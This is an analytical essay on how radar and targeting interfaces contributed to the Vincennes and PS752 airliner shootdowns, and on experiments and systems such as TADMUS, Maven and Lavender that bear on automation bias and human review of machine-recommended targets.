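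The first error concerned the aircraft's identity. Friend-or-foe equipment of the time used several kinds of code, including Mode III, used by both civil and military aircraft, and Mode II, which was military. Throughout the flight, the ship's automatic system received only the Mode III code that the control tower had assigned to flight 655. But the identification supervisor could also send queries from a separate indicator, which accepted replies only from around a chosen distance, and that distance did not follow the aircraft. The supervisor selected flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, while the indicator kept accepting replies from around the airfield.

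A Mode II reply appeared once, with a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The inquiry's best explanation is that the reply came from a military aircraft on the ground, since the weather that day was carrying signals unusually far. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator labeled the aircraft's symbol "F-14" on the large screens.

Those screens were the main source of information for Captain Will Rogers and the senior officers. The four screens, each 42 inches square, could show an aircraft's position, course, speed and a typed label of up to 24 characters, but not its current altitude. For that, an officer had to look down at a small text readout on a console. One screen also drew the airway to Dubai as a single line, although the airway was 20 nautical miles wide. The aircraft was well inside the airway, but Rogers, who had seen airliners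 keep to the center, thought it odd that this one was three or four miles off.

The large screens could therefore display the crew's mistaken conclusion but not the measurement that might have cast doubt on it. The tapes have the aircraft climbing all the way, while crew members remembered something else:

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes | What crew members remembered |
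|---|---|---|
| 25 to 20 | 8,400 feet, rising to 10,000 | The aircraft began to descend (air tracker) |
| 15 | 11,000 feet | 11,000 feet (information coordinator); 7,700 feet (air controller) |
| 12 | 12,370 feet | A report that it had dropped 5,000 to 6,000 feet (radar controller) |
| 10, at launch | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet (air tracker); 10,000 feet and falling (information coordinator) |
| 8, at impact | 13,500 feet | 7,000 feet (missile supervisor) |

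The crew gave these figures to investigators days later, and some may date from after the missile struck. The wreck fell through 7,800 feet 33 seconds after impact. But this can't explain the reports before launch. In the last half minute or so, the information coordinator called out a falling altitude over the internal circuit, at times yelling. The officer advising Rogers on air defense passed this on without checking the console in front of them, which would have shown a climb. "I had no reason to doubt them," the officer said of the sailors who had reported it.

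The mistaken version was also the first to reach the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially said the plane was diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet.

### Stress, displays and a reused number

The inquiry attributed the false reports mostly to stress. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed, suggested "scenario fulfillment": once the information coordinator was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, the coordinator's mind rejected data that did not fit. The inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Time reported the leaked findings under the headline *Blaming Men Not Machines*.

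There is a rival explanation for the reports of descent. In Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Rogers blames a change of track number, among other things. The account goes like this:

1. The Vincennes gave flight 655 the number 4474.
2. The frigate USS Sides detected the same aircraft and reported it over the ships' data link as 4131.
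3. Aegis recognized the two tracks as one aircraft and kept 4131. It had no alert to tell operators that the number had changed.
4. The number 4474 was now free. Another American ship gave it to an A-6, a Navy attack jet that was descending more than 100 miles away, and a British warship relayed the jet's track to the Vincennes.
5. Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" Somebody typed in the number and read out the jet's data, which showed an aircraft coming down from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

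The tapes support part of this. Around the time flight 655 was 20 to 25 miles away, an operator on the Vincennes called up track 4474 for five seconds, which was an aircraft 110 miles away in a different direction, at 11,900 feet. So at least one person looked at the wrong aircraft at a critical moment. Fogarty's team had ruled out a mix-up on the data link because no other aircraft shared the number 4131, but that did not explain what had become of 4474.

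The reused number explains an early report of descent well, but it explains the later ones less well, because the information coordinator was still calling out falling altitudes a minute or more after that five-second look. Rogers also had an obvious interest in an explanation that did not rest on the crew's stress. After comparing the tapes with the testimony, Dotterway sides with Rogers on the second aircraft and concludes that stress mattered less than the inquiry had found. The two explanations are compatible, because a single false reading may have started a belief that stress then sustained.

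The display contributed to both. Aegis showed altitude as a number, so to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to remember an earlier number and compare. People do this badly when someone is shouting, a gun has jammed and the ship is heeling in a hard turn, as the Vincennes was. Crowe, who defended the crew and thought Aegis had performed well, still wanted its displays redesigned. After seeing a mock-up, he wrote that a captain "should have some way of separating crucial information from other data".

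A better screen might not have saved the aircraft, however. Crowe thought the false altitude probably wasn't decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. The contact had taken off from a military airfield, was flying straight at the ship during a battle and had not answered repeated warnings. Its pilot, busy with the climb and two air traffic controllers, was probably not listening to the emergency channel. General George Crist, the commander of American forces in the region, disagreed with Crowe, writing that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

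Rogers also received good information directly from his crew. About three minutes before the launch, an officer who had watched the altitude rising jumped up and said that this might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning. On the Sides, 18 miles away, two sailors identified the plane as a regular airline flight, and their captain judged it no threat. Thinking clearly was probably easier on the Sides because it was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not heading toward it.

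### The TADMUS displays

The Navy responded with a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that researchers began by watching experienced officers work through difficult simulated missions on existing equipment. The officers confused track numbers, for example remembering 7003 as 7033, and remembered climbing aircraft as descending. These were the same kinds of errors made on the Vincennes, but they occurred in simulation rather than combat.

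The researchers then built a prototype to put next to the existing displays. It took over some of the work that officers had been doing from memory:

- A summary of the selected aircraft had an arrow that pointed up, down or level to show the altitude trend.
- A side view plotted the aircraft's height and distance over time, so that a steady climb would appear as a rising line.
- The same view drew the range of the aircraft's likely weapons and of the ship's own.
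- A row of bars beneath it showed the earliest and latest moment for each response, such as a warning.
- Alerts showed how many minutes old they were instead of the clock time at which they had occurred.
- Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current label, along with the assumptions it required.

Eight experienced command teams each worked through two crowded, ambiguous scenarios with an early version of the prototype and two without it. With it, they picked out significantly more of the important aircraft and ships in the early and middle parts of a scenario, though not toward the end, when the threats had become more obvious. They were also more likely to defend the ship in time. They exchanged fewer messages overall, and a smaller share of their requests for clarification were about details like speed and altitude.

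These results are encouraging but limited. The experiment could not separate the effects of the individual displays, so it does not show that a trend arrow prevents mistakes about altitude. Morrison and colleagues also don't report how often teams fired on neutral aircraft, the outcome that matters most after flight 655. A tool that helps crews defend themselves sooner could conceivably make them quicker to shoot at an airliner. The researchers expected the panel of evidence to have the opposite effect, and the officers rated it highly for avoiding such attacks, but those ratings are opinions based on a simulator.

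In user testing, officers disliked a panel of colored squares that compared each aircraft with a typical threat, and they did not use it as intended, so the next version did not include it.

### Flight 752

On January 8, 2020, hours after Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq, Iranian air defenses were on high alert for a counterattack when a Ukrainian Boeing 737 took off from Tehran's main international airport. The crew of one mobile launcher had not correctly realigned its radar after a recent move. Binnie (2020) identifies the launcher as a Tor-M1, a tracked vehicle that carries its own radar and missiles.

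A radar measures direction relative to its own vehicle. To put a target on a map, the system has to know which way the vehicle faces, and in this case the setting was off by 107 degrees. World of Aviation reports that the airliner was flying on a course of 309 degrees, roughly northwest, and that the battery registered 56 degrees, roughly northeast. These figures match the error, since 309 + 107 = 416, which is 56 degrees past a full circle. The airport lies southwest of Tehran, and AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) reports that the crew mistook the departing airliner for a hostile aircraft or missile heading toward the city.

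A misalignment like this is hard to notice because it affects only the direction shown for the target. The target's distance, height and speed would still have been right, and its track would have looked as smooth as any other. At Endsley's first level, perception, the operator may have read everything on the screen correctly. The error arose before any symbol appeared, so a clearer display would still have shown the wrong direction.

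According to AIN, the air-defense coordination center had cleared the flight to depart, so it had the information the operator lacked. Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims* reports that the operator tried to contact command by radio, failed, and decided to fire. The radio was the only check on the launcher's alignment that did not depend on the launcher itself.

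Nearly all of this comes from Iran's aviation authority, and there are reasons to be cautious about it. Iran admitted to the shoot-down only after Canada had announced it, as Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, recalls in the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*. The first report, in July 2020, gave the error as 107 degrees, while the final report, in March 2021, gave 105. Neither explains why the crew did not notice the misalignment earlier, and the final report does not describe the quality of the crew's training or supervision. Blaming one operator's mistake also suits that operator's superiors. The misalignment is still plausible, and the lesson for designers would hold even if other failures contributed.

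### Putting back what the chain discards

A trend indicator is the simplest remedy for these failures. Software compares an aircraft's current altitude with its altitude some seconds earlier and draws an arrow up or down. Flight 655 rose from 11,000 feet to 12,370 between 15 and 12 miles out, so the arrow would have pointed up while the information coordinator was shouting that it was falling. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens. Crowe also asked for "ascending" or "descending", which is better because an officer who sees only a number still has to do the comparison. The designer has to choose how large a change triggers the arrow. If the threshold is too small, radar noise will make the arrow flicker for an aircraft in level flight, and crews will learn to ignore it.

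Showing the age of data would have helped with the false identity. The crew treated the Mode II reply as a lasting fact about the aircraft. They might have doubted that identity if the label had read "military code: once, 3 minutes ago; civil code: now". Designers can also fade or hollow out an aircraft's symbol when the radar no longer detects the aircraft and the software is only estimating its position.

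Sensor readings can also conflict, and most displays resolve the conflict without showing it to the operator. Just before impact, flight 655's transponder gave its altitude as 12,900 feet, while the ship's radar measured up to 13,500. That difference was harmless, but there was also a harmful one: the supervisor's indicator showed a military code, while the automatic system had only a civil one. Operators had to compare two separate readouts to find this conflict. A display could flag it on the aircraft's symbol and show that the military reply came from an airfield the aircraft had already left. Fogarty recommended a more basic fix, which was to make the indicator follow the selected aircraft so that the false reply doesn't appear at all.

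For flight 752, the screen would have had to show a disagreement between the launcher's data and an outside source. Airliners broadcast their position and course. If the launcher's screen had shown that broadcast together with its radar track, the operator would have seen two aircraft at the same height and speed, flying in directions 107 degrees apart. Showing the airport on the map might also have been enough, since departing planes would have appeared to take off from empty ground. An enemy can fake a broadcast, so it can't prove that an aircraft is harmless, but a mismatch with the radar track can still show a crew that its own equipment needs checking.

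The most ambitious remedy is ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed around 1990, originally for industrial plants. Ordinary displays show measurements, and the operator has to work out what they permit. An ecological display draws the limits, such as those set by physics and the equipment, so the operator can see them directly. Some airliner speed displays do this in a limited way. They mark the wing's stall speed on the same scale as the current speed, so the pilot sees the remaining margin as a gap. In experiments with a simulated water-heating plant, operators with ecological displays did better than those with ordinary ones mainly on hard problems, such as diagnosing faults.

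The TADMUS weapon ranges and response bars work on the same principle, showing the time left to act as a distance. On the Vincennes, that distance would have depended on the weapon range the display used. According to the intelligence the ship had received, an F-14 modified to drop bombs would have to come within two miles. The aircraft was 10 miles away when the ship fired its first missile, closing at a little over six miles a minute, so a two-mile ring would have shown Rogers that he had more than a minute to spare. But Rogers believed that F-14s could also carry Maverick missiles, which have a range of up to 13 miles, and a 13-mile ring would have shown that the aircraft was already close enough to fire. An ecological display makes limits easy to see, even when they are wrong because the aircraft has been mislabeled. It would not have helped the crew in Iran, where the false direction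 would have put the airliner's path straight through the zone they were defending.

All of these remedies take up screen space and the operator's attention. The TADMUS prototype gave full detail only for the aircraft an officer had selected and small summaries for the highest-priority others, which a person or the system still had to choose. These remedies also can't stop a shot that is already under way, a problem that is clearer in the friendly-fire cases involving Patriot crews in 2003 and the cruiser USS Gettysburg in 2024.

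### Experiments on showing uncertainty

A display could also show how sure the system is. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control*, a recent study, tests this on the Tactical Awareness Kit, a digital map for troops. Recognition software suggests what each target is, and the map shows how uncertain the suggestion is, using either a text label beside the target or a dot that gives details when the user hovers over it. An Army simulation supplies the moving units and pauses at decision points so that researchers can ask users what they think is going on. The study's main contribution is this cheap, repeatable way of testing such displays before taking them into the field. The label is always visible but adds clutter, while the dot keeps the map clean but helps only users who already have a doubt.

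Most of the other evidence is older or comes from civilian tasks, and it shows that how a display presents uncertainty matters a great deal. In 2016, Ian Ruginski and colleagues showed people hurricane forecasts in several formats, including the cone that widens as the forecast becomes less certain. Many viewers thought the widening cone meant the storm was growing, and expected more damage later on. An air-defense crew could similarly misread an ellipse showing uncertainty about an aircraft's position as a sign that the aircraft is large or that there are several.

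People can use information about uncertainty well when its format suits the decision. In a 2012 experiment, Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc asked people to decide each night whether to pay to salt roads against ice. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only a predicted temperature, and they trusted the forecast more. Unlike these participants, air-defense crews rarely have a clear cost for each kind of mistake, a number that relates directly to that cost, or many chances to learn.

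In 2002, Richard Finger and Ann Bisantz ran the experiment closest to a radar console. Participants decided whether contacts were hostile or friendly, using icons blurred to show how uncertain each identification was. Those who saw only the blurred icons did as well as or better than those who also saw numerical probabilities. This suggests that blurring an icon can show uncertainty without adding text to a crowded screen, at least for students in a laboratory.

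Display design may also reduce the kind of thinking that misled the Vincennes crew. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison), a companion paper from the TADMUS program, cites a 1988 study in which Army intelligence analysts tended to look for evidence that confirmed their first guess. They did this less when the display explicitly showed how uncertain the locations of enemy units were. A 1993 study found the same bias among Navy personnel trained in air defense. Officers who tried early versions of the TADMUS displays also wanted to see the raw data before deciding to fire, and the designers kept it available.

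None of these experiments tested people who expected to die within a minute if they guessed wrong. Under that pressure, a blurred symbol might persuade a crew to wait and ask a nearby ship, or it might lead them to treat every doubtful aircraft as an attacker. The Vincennes crew started with a similarly uncertain label, "unidentified assumed hostile", before anyone mentioned an F-14. Crowe thought they would probably have fired even if that label had never changed.

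## Approving a target the machine recommends

A radar label leaves the crew to decide what to do about the aircraft, but many newer systems also propose what to attack. Software searches drone video, satellite pictures or intelligence files for whatever its designers trained it to find, and puts the results in a queue, often in order of priority. The first entry might show a photograph with a box around a vehicle, a map position, the word "tank" and a score of 0.91. The operator can usually accept the target, reject it or investigate.

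Accepting a recommendation takes a click, which sends the target to whoever assigns the weapon. Rejecting it takes about as long. Investigating is the choice most likely to expose a mistake, but it can mean sending a drone back for another look or calling a nearby unit, which takes minutes while the queue grows.

Armed forces call software that recommends targets a decision-support system, because a person must act on its output before anything happens. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) records a warning from Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross that this person could become a "rubber stamp". Davison also pointed out that software that detects the shape of a tank does not judge whether it is legal to attack that tank at that moment. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) argues that a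 human at the end of the process may provide only the appearance of control, and that focusing on the final decision distracts from earlier stages, such as preparing the data.

### Two kinds of mistake

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking other evidence. It produces two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is accepting a wrong recommendation, such as approving a strike on a tractor that the software has labeled a tank. An error of omission is missing something because the software did not flag it.

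A targeting queue can omit an enemy launcher. Less obviously, it can omit a bus parked behind a real tank, if the software recognizes tanks but not buses. An operator who looks only at the box around the tank may approve a correctly labeled target and kill the people on the bus.

Errors of commission are easier to study because researchers only have to make the computer give wrong directions. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) cites a 1999 experiment in which people watched gauges while doing a tracking task. Of the 40 participants, 39 followed incorrect automated directions even though they could have checked them.

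Errors of omission are also harder for operators to notice, because nothing on the screen marks them. An empty patch of map could mean that the software searched the area and found nothing, or that cloud hid the ground. In the experiment in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), the AI sometimes shows the message "No advice available" instead of a recommendation. A targeting map could similarly distinguish the two cases by shading areas that were hidden from the sensors.

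### Choosing a Tomahawk

Around 2000, the US Navy was designing a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. A single strike might involve 128 missiles. If an enemy air-defense launcher switched on its radar, an operator would have to choose which missile to divert. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether the computer should rank the options.

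Sixty-four engineering students received a printed table with missiles down the side and targets across the top. In one round, circles beside three candidate missiles showed the computer's ranking, from black for the best fit to white for a poor one. The other round had no circles. Half of the students also received intelligence in their briefing that the computer's formula could not take into account and that made its first choice wrong.

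Students decided significantly faster with the circles. Their accuracy with and without the ranking did not differ significantly overall, but with it they made more mistakes when the computer was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). They also decided just as quickly when the computer was wrong, so the conflict between the ranking and the briefing does not seem to have slowed them.

This was a small experiment with paper and stopwatches, and the students who got the extra intelligence may have had a harder problem. Cummings and Guerlain say that the accuracy test does not establish cause and effect. Still, they dropped the ranking from the next prototype. The computer would rule out missiles that lacked the fuel or the right warhead, and the operator would choose among the rest without a recommendation. This division is sensible because the first job follows fixed rules, while the second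 depends on things the computer may not know. Omission errors are still possible, since an operator won't consider a missile that the filter has wrongly removed.

Workload matters as well. In the four-drone simulation that Cummings and Mitchell used to study fan-out, messages in a chat window canceled some of the targets. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* reports that the 12 participants destroyed seven wrong targets in the busy sessions and one in the quieter sessions. Cummings and Mitchell see automation bias among the people whose drones fired automatically unless they objected. But among people who fired by hand, those with only a table of text also made more of these errors than those with a timeline, and the differences between the versions were not significant. Participants being too busy to read the messages would explain the result at least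 as well.

### Friend or enemy

Much larger experiments have since used a simpler task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, based on a few visible features such as the shape of its tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

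In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the instructions described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated rate was 19 percent for people least familiar with AI, 29 percent for those moderately familiar, and 22 percent for those most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology and more knowledge corrects this.

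That may be right, but changing an answer is not a mistake if the advice is correct. The participants also had little skill to rely on, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to listen to advice, so the experiment is weak evidence about when trained people abandon a sound judgment.

In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to people with more training, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public.

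Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice, their statistical model estimated rates of about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public. The cadets had also scored 77 percent during practice, compared with 52 percent for the public. A gap remains after the model adjusts for this, so skill at the task may not fully explain it. However, the cadets took the test three years after the public did, and familiarity with AI had grown in between.

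The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, a mistake researchers call algorithm aversion. That figure is probably far too high. The public's total of 1,592 trials is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 1,560), so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer. A participant who kept that answer would count as rejecting the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

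Their historical example of aversion has a similar problem. They write that the Vincennes's Aegis system correctly identified flight 655 as an airliner and that the crew rejected that identification. Aegis did record the climb and the civil code correctly, but the aircraft's label was "unidentified assumed hostile", so the crew had no correct recommendation to reject.

The cadets' results suggest that training can help, but it has limits. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compares Airbus and Boeing cockpit designs and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

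### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) made the stakes more vivid in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, where the instructions reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants saw eight gray pictures of places for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then came back without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had. After a robot gave its opinion, they could change their answer, and then they decided whether to fire a missile.

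The participants didn't know that the robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their identification 58 percent of the time in the first experiment, with 135 people, and 67 percent in the second, with 423.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
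| Identification reversed after disagreement | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decision on firing reversed after disagreement | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. People reversed their identification in 68 percent of disagreements with a humanoid that talked and gestured, and in 65 percent with a machine that only displayed its verdict in a text box. Removing the friendly voice from a weapon's interface won't do much to stop people deferring to it, though it may still be a good idea.

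These rates look far higher than Horowitz and Kahn's 23 percent, but Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases where the advice contradicted the participant. In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft survey, random advice would have done so in about half of the rounds. If nearly all the changes came in those rounds, the rate for them was closer to 45 percent.

"Overtrust" is a slightly unfair word for what Holbrook's participants did. They could not look at the symbol again after it vanished, and they had no feedback or information about how often the robot was right. In the second experiment, they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Taking its advice was a reasonable response to what they had been told, but it made them worse at the task because the advice carried no information. A real operator can usually look at the picture again, but may know just as little about how often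 the software is right.

*Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical military decisions, found more suspicion. Participants often questioned a robot adviser's moral authority, and none described following it blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Both results may be right, because people can distrust a machine's ethics and still believe it is better at recognizing trucks. People may also defer to a machine without noticing, so their written explanations are weak evidence of how often they do.

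Simulations with civilians can show that something happens and what makes it more or less likely, because researchers can assign people at random to different screens. They can't be used to estimate how often a trained targeting officer approves a wrong target. Holbrook and colleagues say their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. A professional has more practice and more to lose, but also gets more tired and may have approved hundreds of correct recommendations that week. Those correct recommendations probably make professionals worse at catching a wrong one. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

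### Why most alerts can be wrong

Operators could defer sensibly to the software if they knew how often its recommendations were correct, but this rate is easy to misjudge. Suppose a system watches 1,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile, and flags 99 percent of the hostile tracks and 2 percent of the others. It would flag about 30 tracks, of which only about 10 would be hostile.

- It flags 9.9 of the 10 hostile tracks (10 × 0.99).
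- It also flags 19.8 of the 990 harmless ones (990 × 0.02).
- Out of 29.7 alerts, 9.9 are right, which is one in three.

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise that this system catches 99 percent of threats. An operator who hears that and approves every alert would attack about 20 harmless objects for every 10 hostile ones, because harmless tracks outnumber hostile ones 99 to 1 and even a small error rate produces many false alerts. Psychologists call the mistake of ignoring that ratio base-rate neglect.

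The same software with the same error rates behaves very differently elsewhere:

| Hostile tracks among 1,000 | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 20.0 | 5% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 19.8 | 33% |
| 100 | 99.0 | 18.0 | 85% |

A crew that learned to trust the system in heavy fighting, where 85 percent of alerts were right, might move to a quiet sector where 5 percent are right, and the screen would look the same.

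A score of 0.99 beside the target would make this worse if the operator read it as a 99 percent chance that the target is hostile. The operator needs to know what share of alerts turn out to be right in this sector under current conditions, preferably as a count, such as "of the last 30 alerts in this sector, 10 were hostile". The screen should also show how many tracks the system has examined and when the sector last changed, so the operator can tell when an old record no longer applies.

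Those counts are hard to collect in a war. A missile may destroy the evidence of what an accepted target was, and nobody may look at a rejected one again. Units could send a random sample of alerts to analysts who take as long as they need. They would have to sample unflagged tracks too, because a record of alerts alone would not reveal omissions.

In the same example, suppose the operator examines separate evidence and judges each alert correctly 90 percent of the time. The operator would then approve 8.9 of the hostile tracks and 2.0 of the harmless ones, so about 82 percent of approvals would be right instead of 33 percent. The evidence must be separate for this to work, because an operator who studies the same blurry picture that the software misclassified is likely to make the same mistake.

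### The Maven Smart System

The best-known American system for nominating targets is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the US Defense Department started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Kahn and colleagues describe the system as combining computer vision, machine learning and data integration.

In a February 2024 Bloomberg article, Katrina Manson described what operators see when they use Maven. The system puts data from many sources on one map, with possible targets outlined in yellow and friendly forces or no-strike areas outlined in blue. The operator opens a detection, accepts or rejects it, and can send an approved target on to the people or systems that will fire. A senior targeting officer described the work as "Accept. Accept. Accept." and estimated that they could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared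 with 30 without it.

The time per target works out to 45 seconds with the software and two minutes without it. The software may save time on copying coordinates between programs, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean less judgment. But the same article reported that Maven correctly identified tanks about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps, and that Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in snow. If those figures still held, an officer saying "accept" three times in a row would often be wrong. The software has probably improved since, but its accuracy depends on conditions, such as snow, that the operator has to keep in mind.

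Kahn and colleagues report that the 18th Airborne Corps, using 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. They describe this as cutting the time needed by a factor of 100, but those figures show a hundredfold cut in staff, and the time saved may be different. Far fewer people now see each target before the final approval, and the cut may have removed a clerk who would have noticed that a coordinate fell on a clinic.

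US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran, getting information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Kahn and colleagues consider such tools a key part of how the United States struck thousands of targets in a short time. We can't tell from the number of strikes or the speed how many nominations operators rejected. The rejection rate would be one of the most useful numbers to publish, since a rate near zero would mean the software is nearly perfect or people have stopped checking.

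### Lavender and the 20 seconds

Lavender, an Israeli system, uses intelligence about people to recommend targets. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that early in the war the army treated its output almost like an order. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target and reviewing dozens a day. By this account, the main check was whether the target was a man, although officers knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

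The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that an attack would comply with international law and the military's own rules.

Kahn and colleagues side partly with the military. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they write that the early reports of decisions made in seconds were likely incorrect, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected confidence levels that human commanders had accepted. Without the system's logs, nobody outside the military can determine how long the reviews took. The accounts may also differ because the officers described one unit or a few weeks, while the military described its written procedure.

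The interface still matters even given the account about confidence levels. A commander who accepts a lower score puts more names in the queue, so each analyst has less time per name or approves fewer of them. If the officers' description is accurate, the check was also badly matched to the likely errors. Confirming that a target is a man would catch a phone that now belongs to a militant's wife, but not one that belongs to a brother or a neighbor with the same name. More time per name would not help much unless the screen showed why the system had linked the person to an armed group.

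### The moral buffer

Cummings, a former Navy pilot who was then teaching at MIT, argues that a weapon's interface can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves ethically from what they do. The distance is partly physical, since a missile controller may be 1,000 miles from the target. Operators can also treat the computer as the one who decided and think, "I was only following the recommendation." One example is a military mission-planning program whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog.

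Most of the evidence is indirect. Cummings cites Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, in which an experimenter told people to give what they believed were electric shocks to a stranger. Sixty percent refused when the stranger was in the same room, and 70 percent refused when they had to press the stranger's hand onto a metal plate. Cummings gives 70 percent as the figure for when the stranger was in sight, and reports that 35 percent refused when the stranger was in another room. People refused more often when the stranger was closer, but their orders came from a person, not a computer. Cummings also cites interviews with 29 computer science students, which suggested that educated users hold computers at least partly responsible for errors.

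A screen can make people feel closer to a target as well as farther away. Surveys have found symptoms of post-traumatic stress in a small share of US drone crews, who may watch a person for days and then see the results of the strike in detail. A row in a queue with a score next to it probably creates much more emotional distance than live video.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test, in which 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone that ran into ten emergencies. The screen listed six possible actions, and an AI grayed out the ones it classified as unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one to choose from. In the last round, the drone crashed whatever they did.

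People who had only one action left felt less responsible for the crash than people who had two, four or six. They also felt they had contributed less to it and understood the situation less well, but they had made faster and more accurate decisions. With two, four or six options, people felt about equally responsible and performed about equally well.

An accept button beside a single nominated target looks a lot like the one-option screen. Participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. The comparison isn't exact, because rejecting every action could not save the drone, whereas rejecting a target spares that target. Feeling responsible is also different from being careful. The AI in this study never removed the right answer from the list in the first nine rounds, and simply agreeing works best when software is that good. When the software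 is less reliable, the same habit leads people to approve wrong targets without feeling that they made the decision.

Offering a second option may be enough to avoid this, if it is a real one. Woodcock reports that the Dutch researcher Jurriaan van Diggelen suggested systems present several courses of action with the pros and cons of each, so that users take a more critical view. For a target, the options might be to strike now, to watch for another hour, or to use a smaller weapon.

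### Making people check

The most popular remedy is to have operators record their own judgment before they see the machine's, but this isn't enough on its own. In experiments by Horowitz and Kahn and by Holbrook and colleagues, all participants answered first, and many still changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

The first judgment is more useful if nobody can revise it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's advice decides. In simulations using more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and deepfake detection, the procedure was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who took advice from the AI in the usual way. It needed a second person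 in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the task.

The gain came from cases in which the AI was right. When correct advice contradicted an answer people had already given, they adopted it only 34 percent of the time, whereas the second person agreed with the AI in 71 percent of such cases. When the AI was wrong, the new procedure did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice, because people working separately tended to find the same cases confusing.

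The procedure is a poor fit for approving attacks. Berger and colleagues treat both kinds of error as equally bad, but a wrongly approved strike can't be undone, while a rejected target can often be looked at again. If the person and the AI both call a bus a missile launcher, the procedure accepts their answer without consulting a second person. A safer version would consult the second person only when the first person and the AI agree to attack, and would let any disagreement block the strike until somebody finds new evidence. This would prevent more wrong attacks but miss more real targets. It would probably also need more staff than the original in a unit that attacks a large share of the nominated targets.

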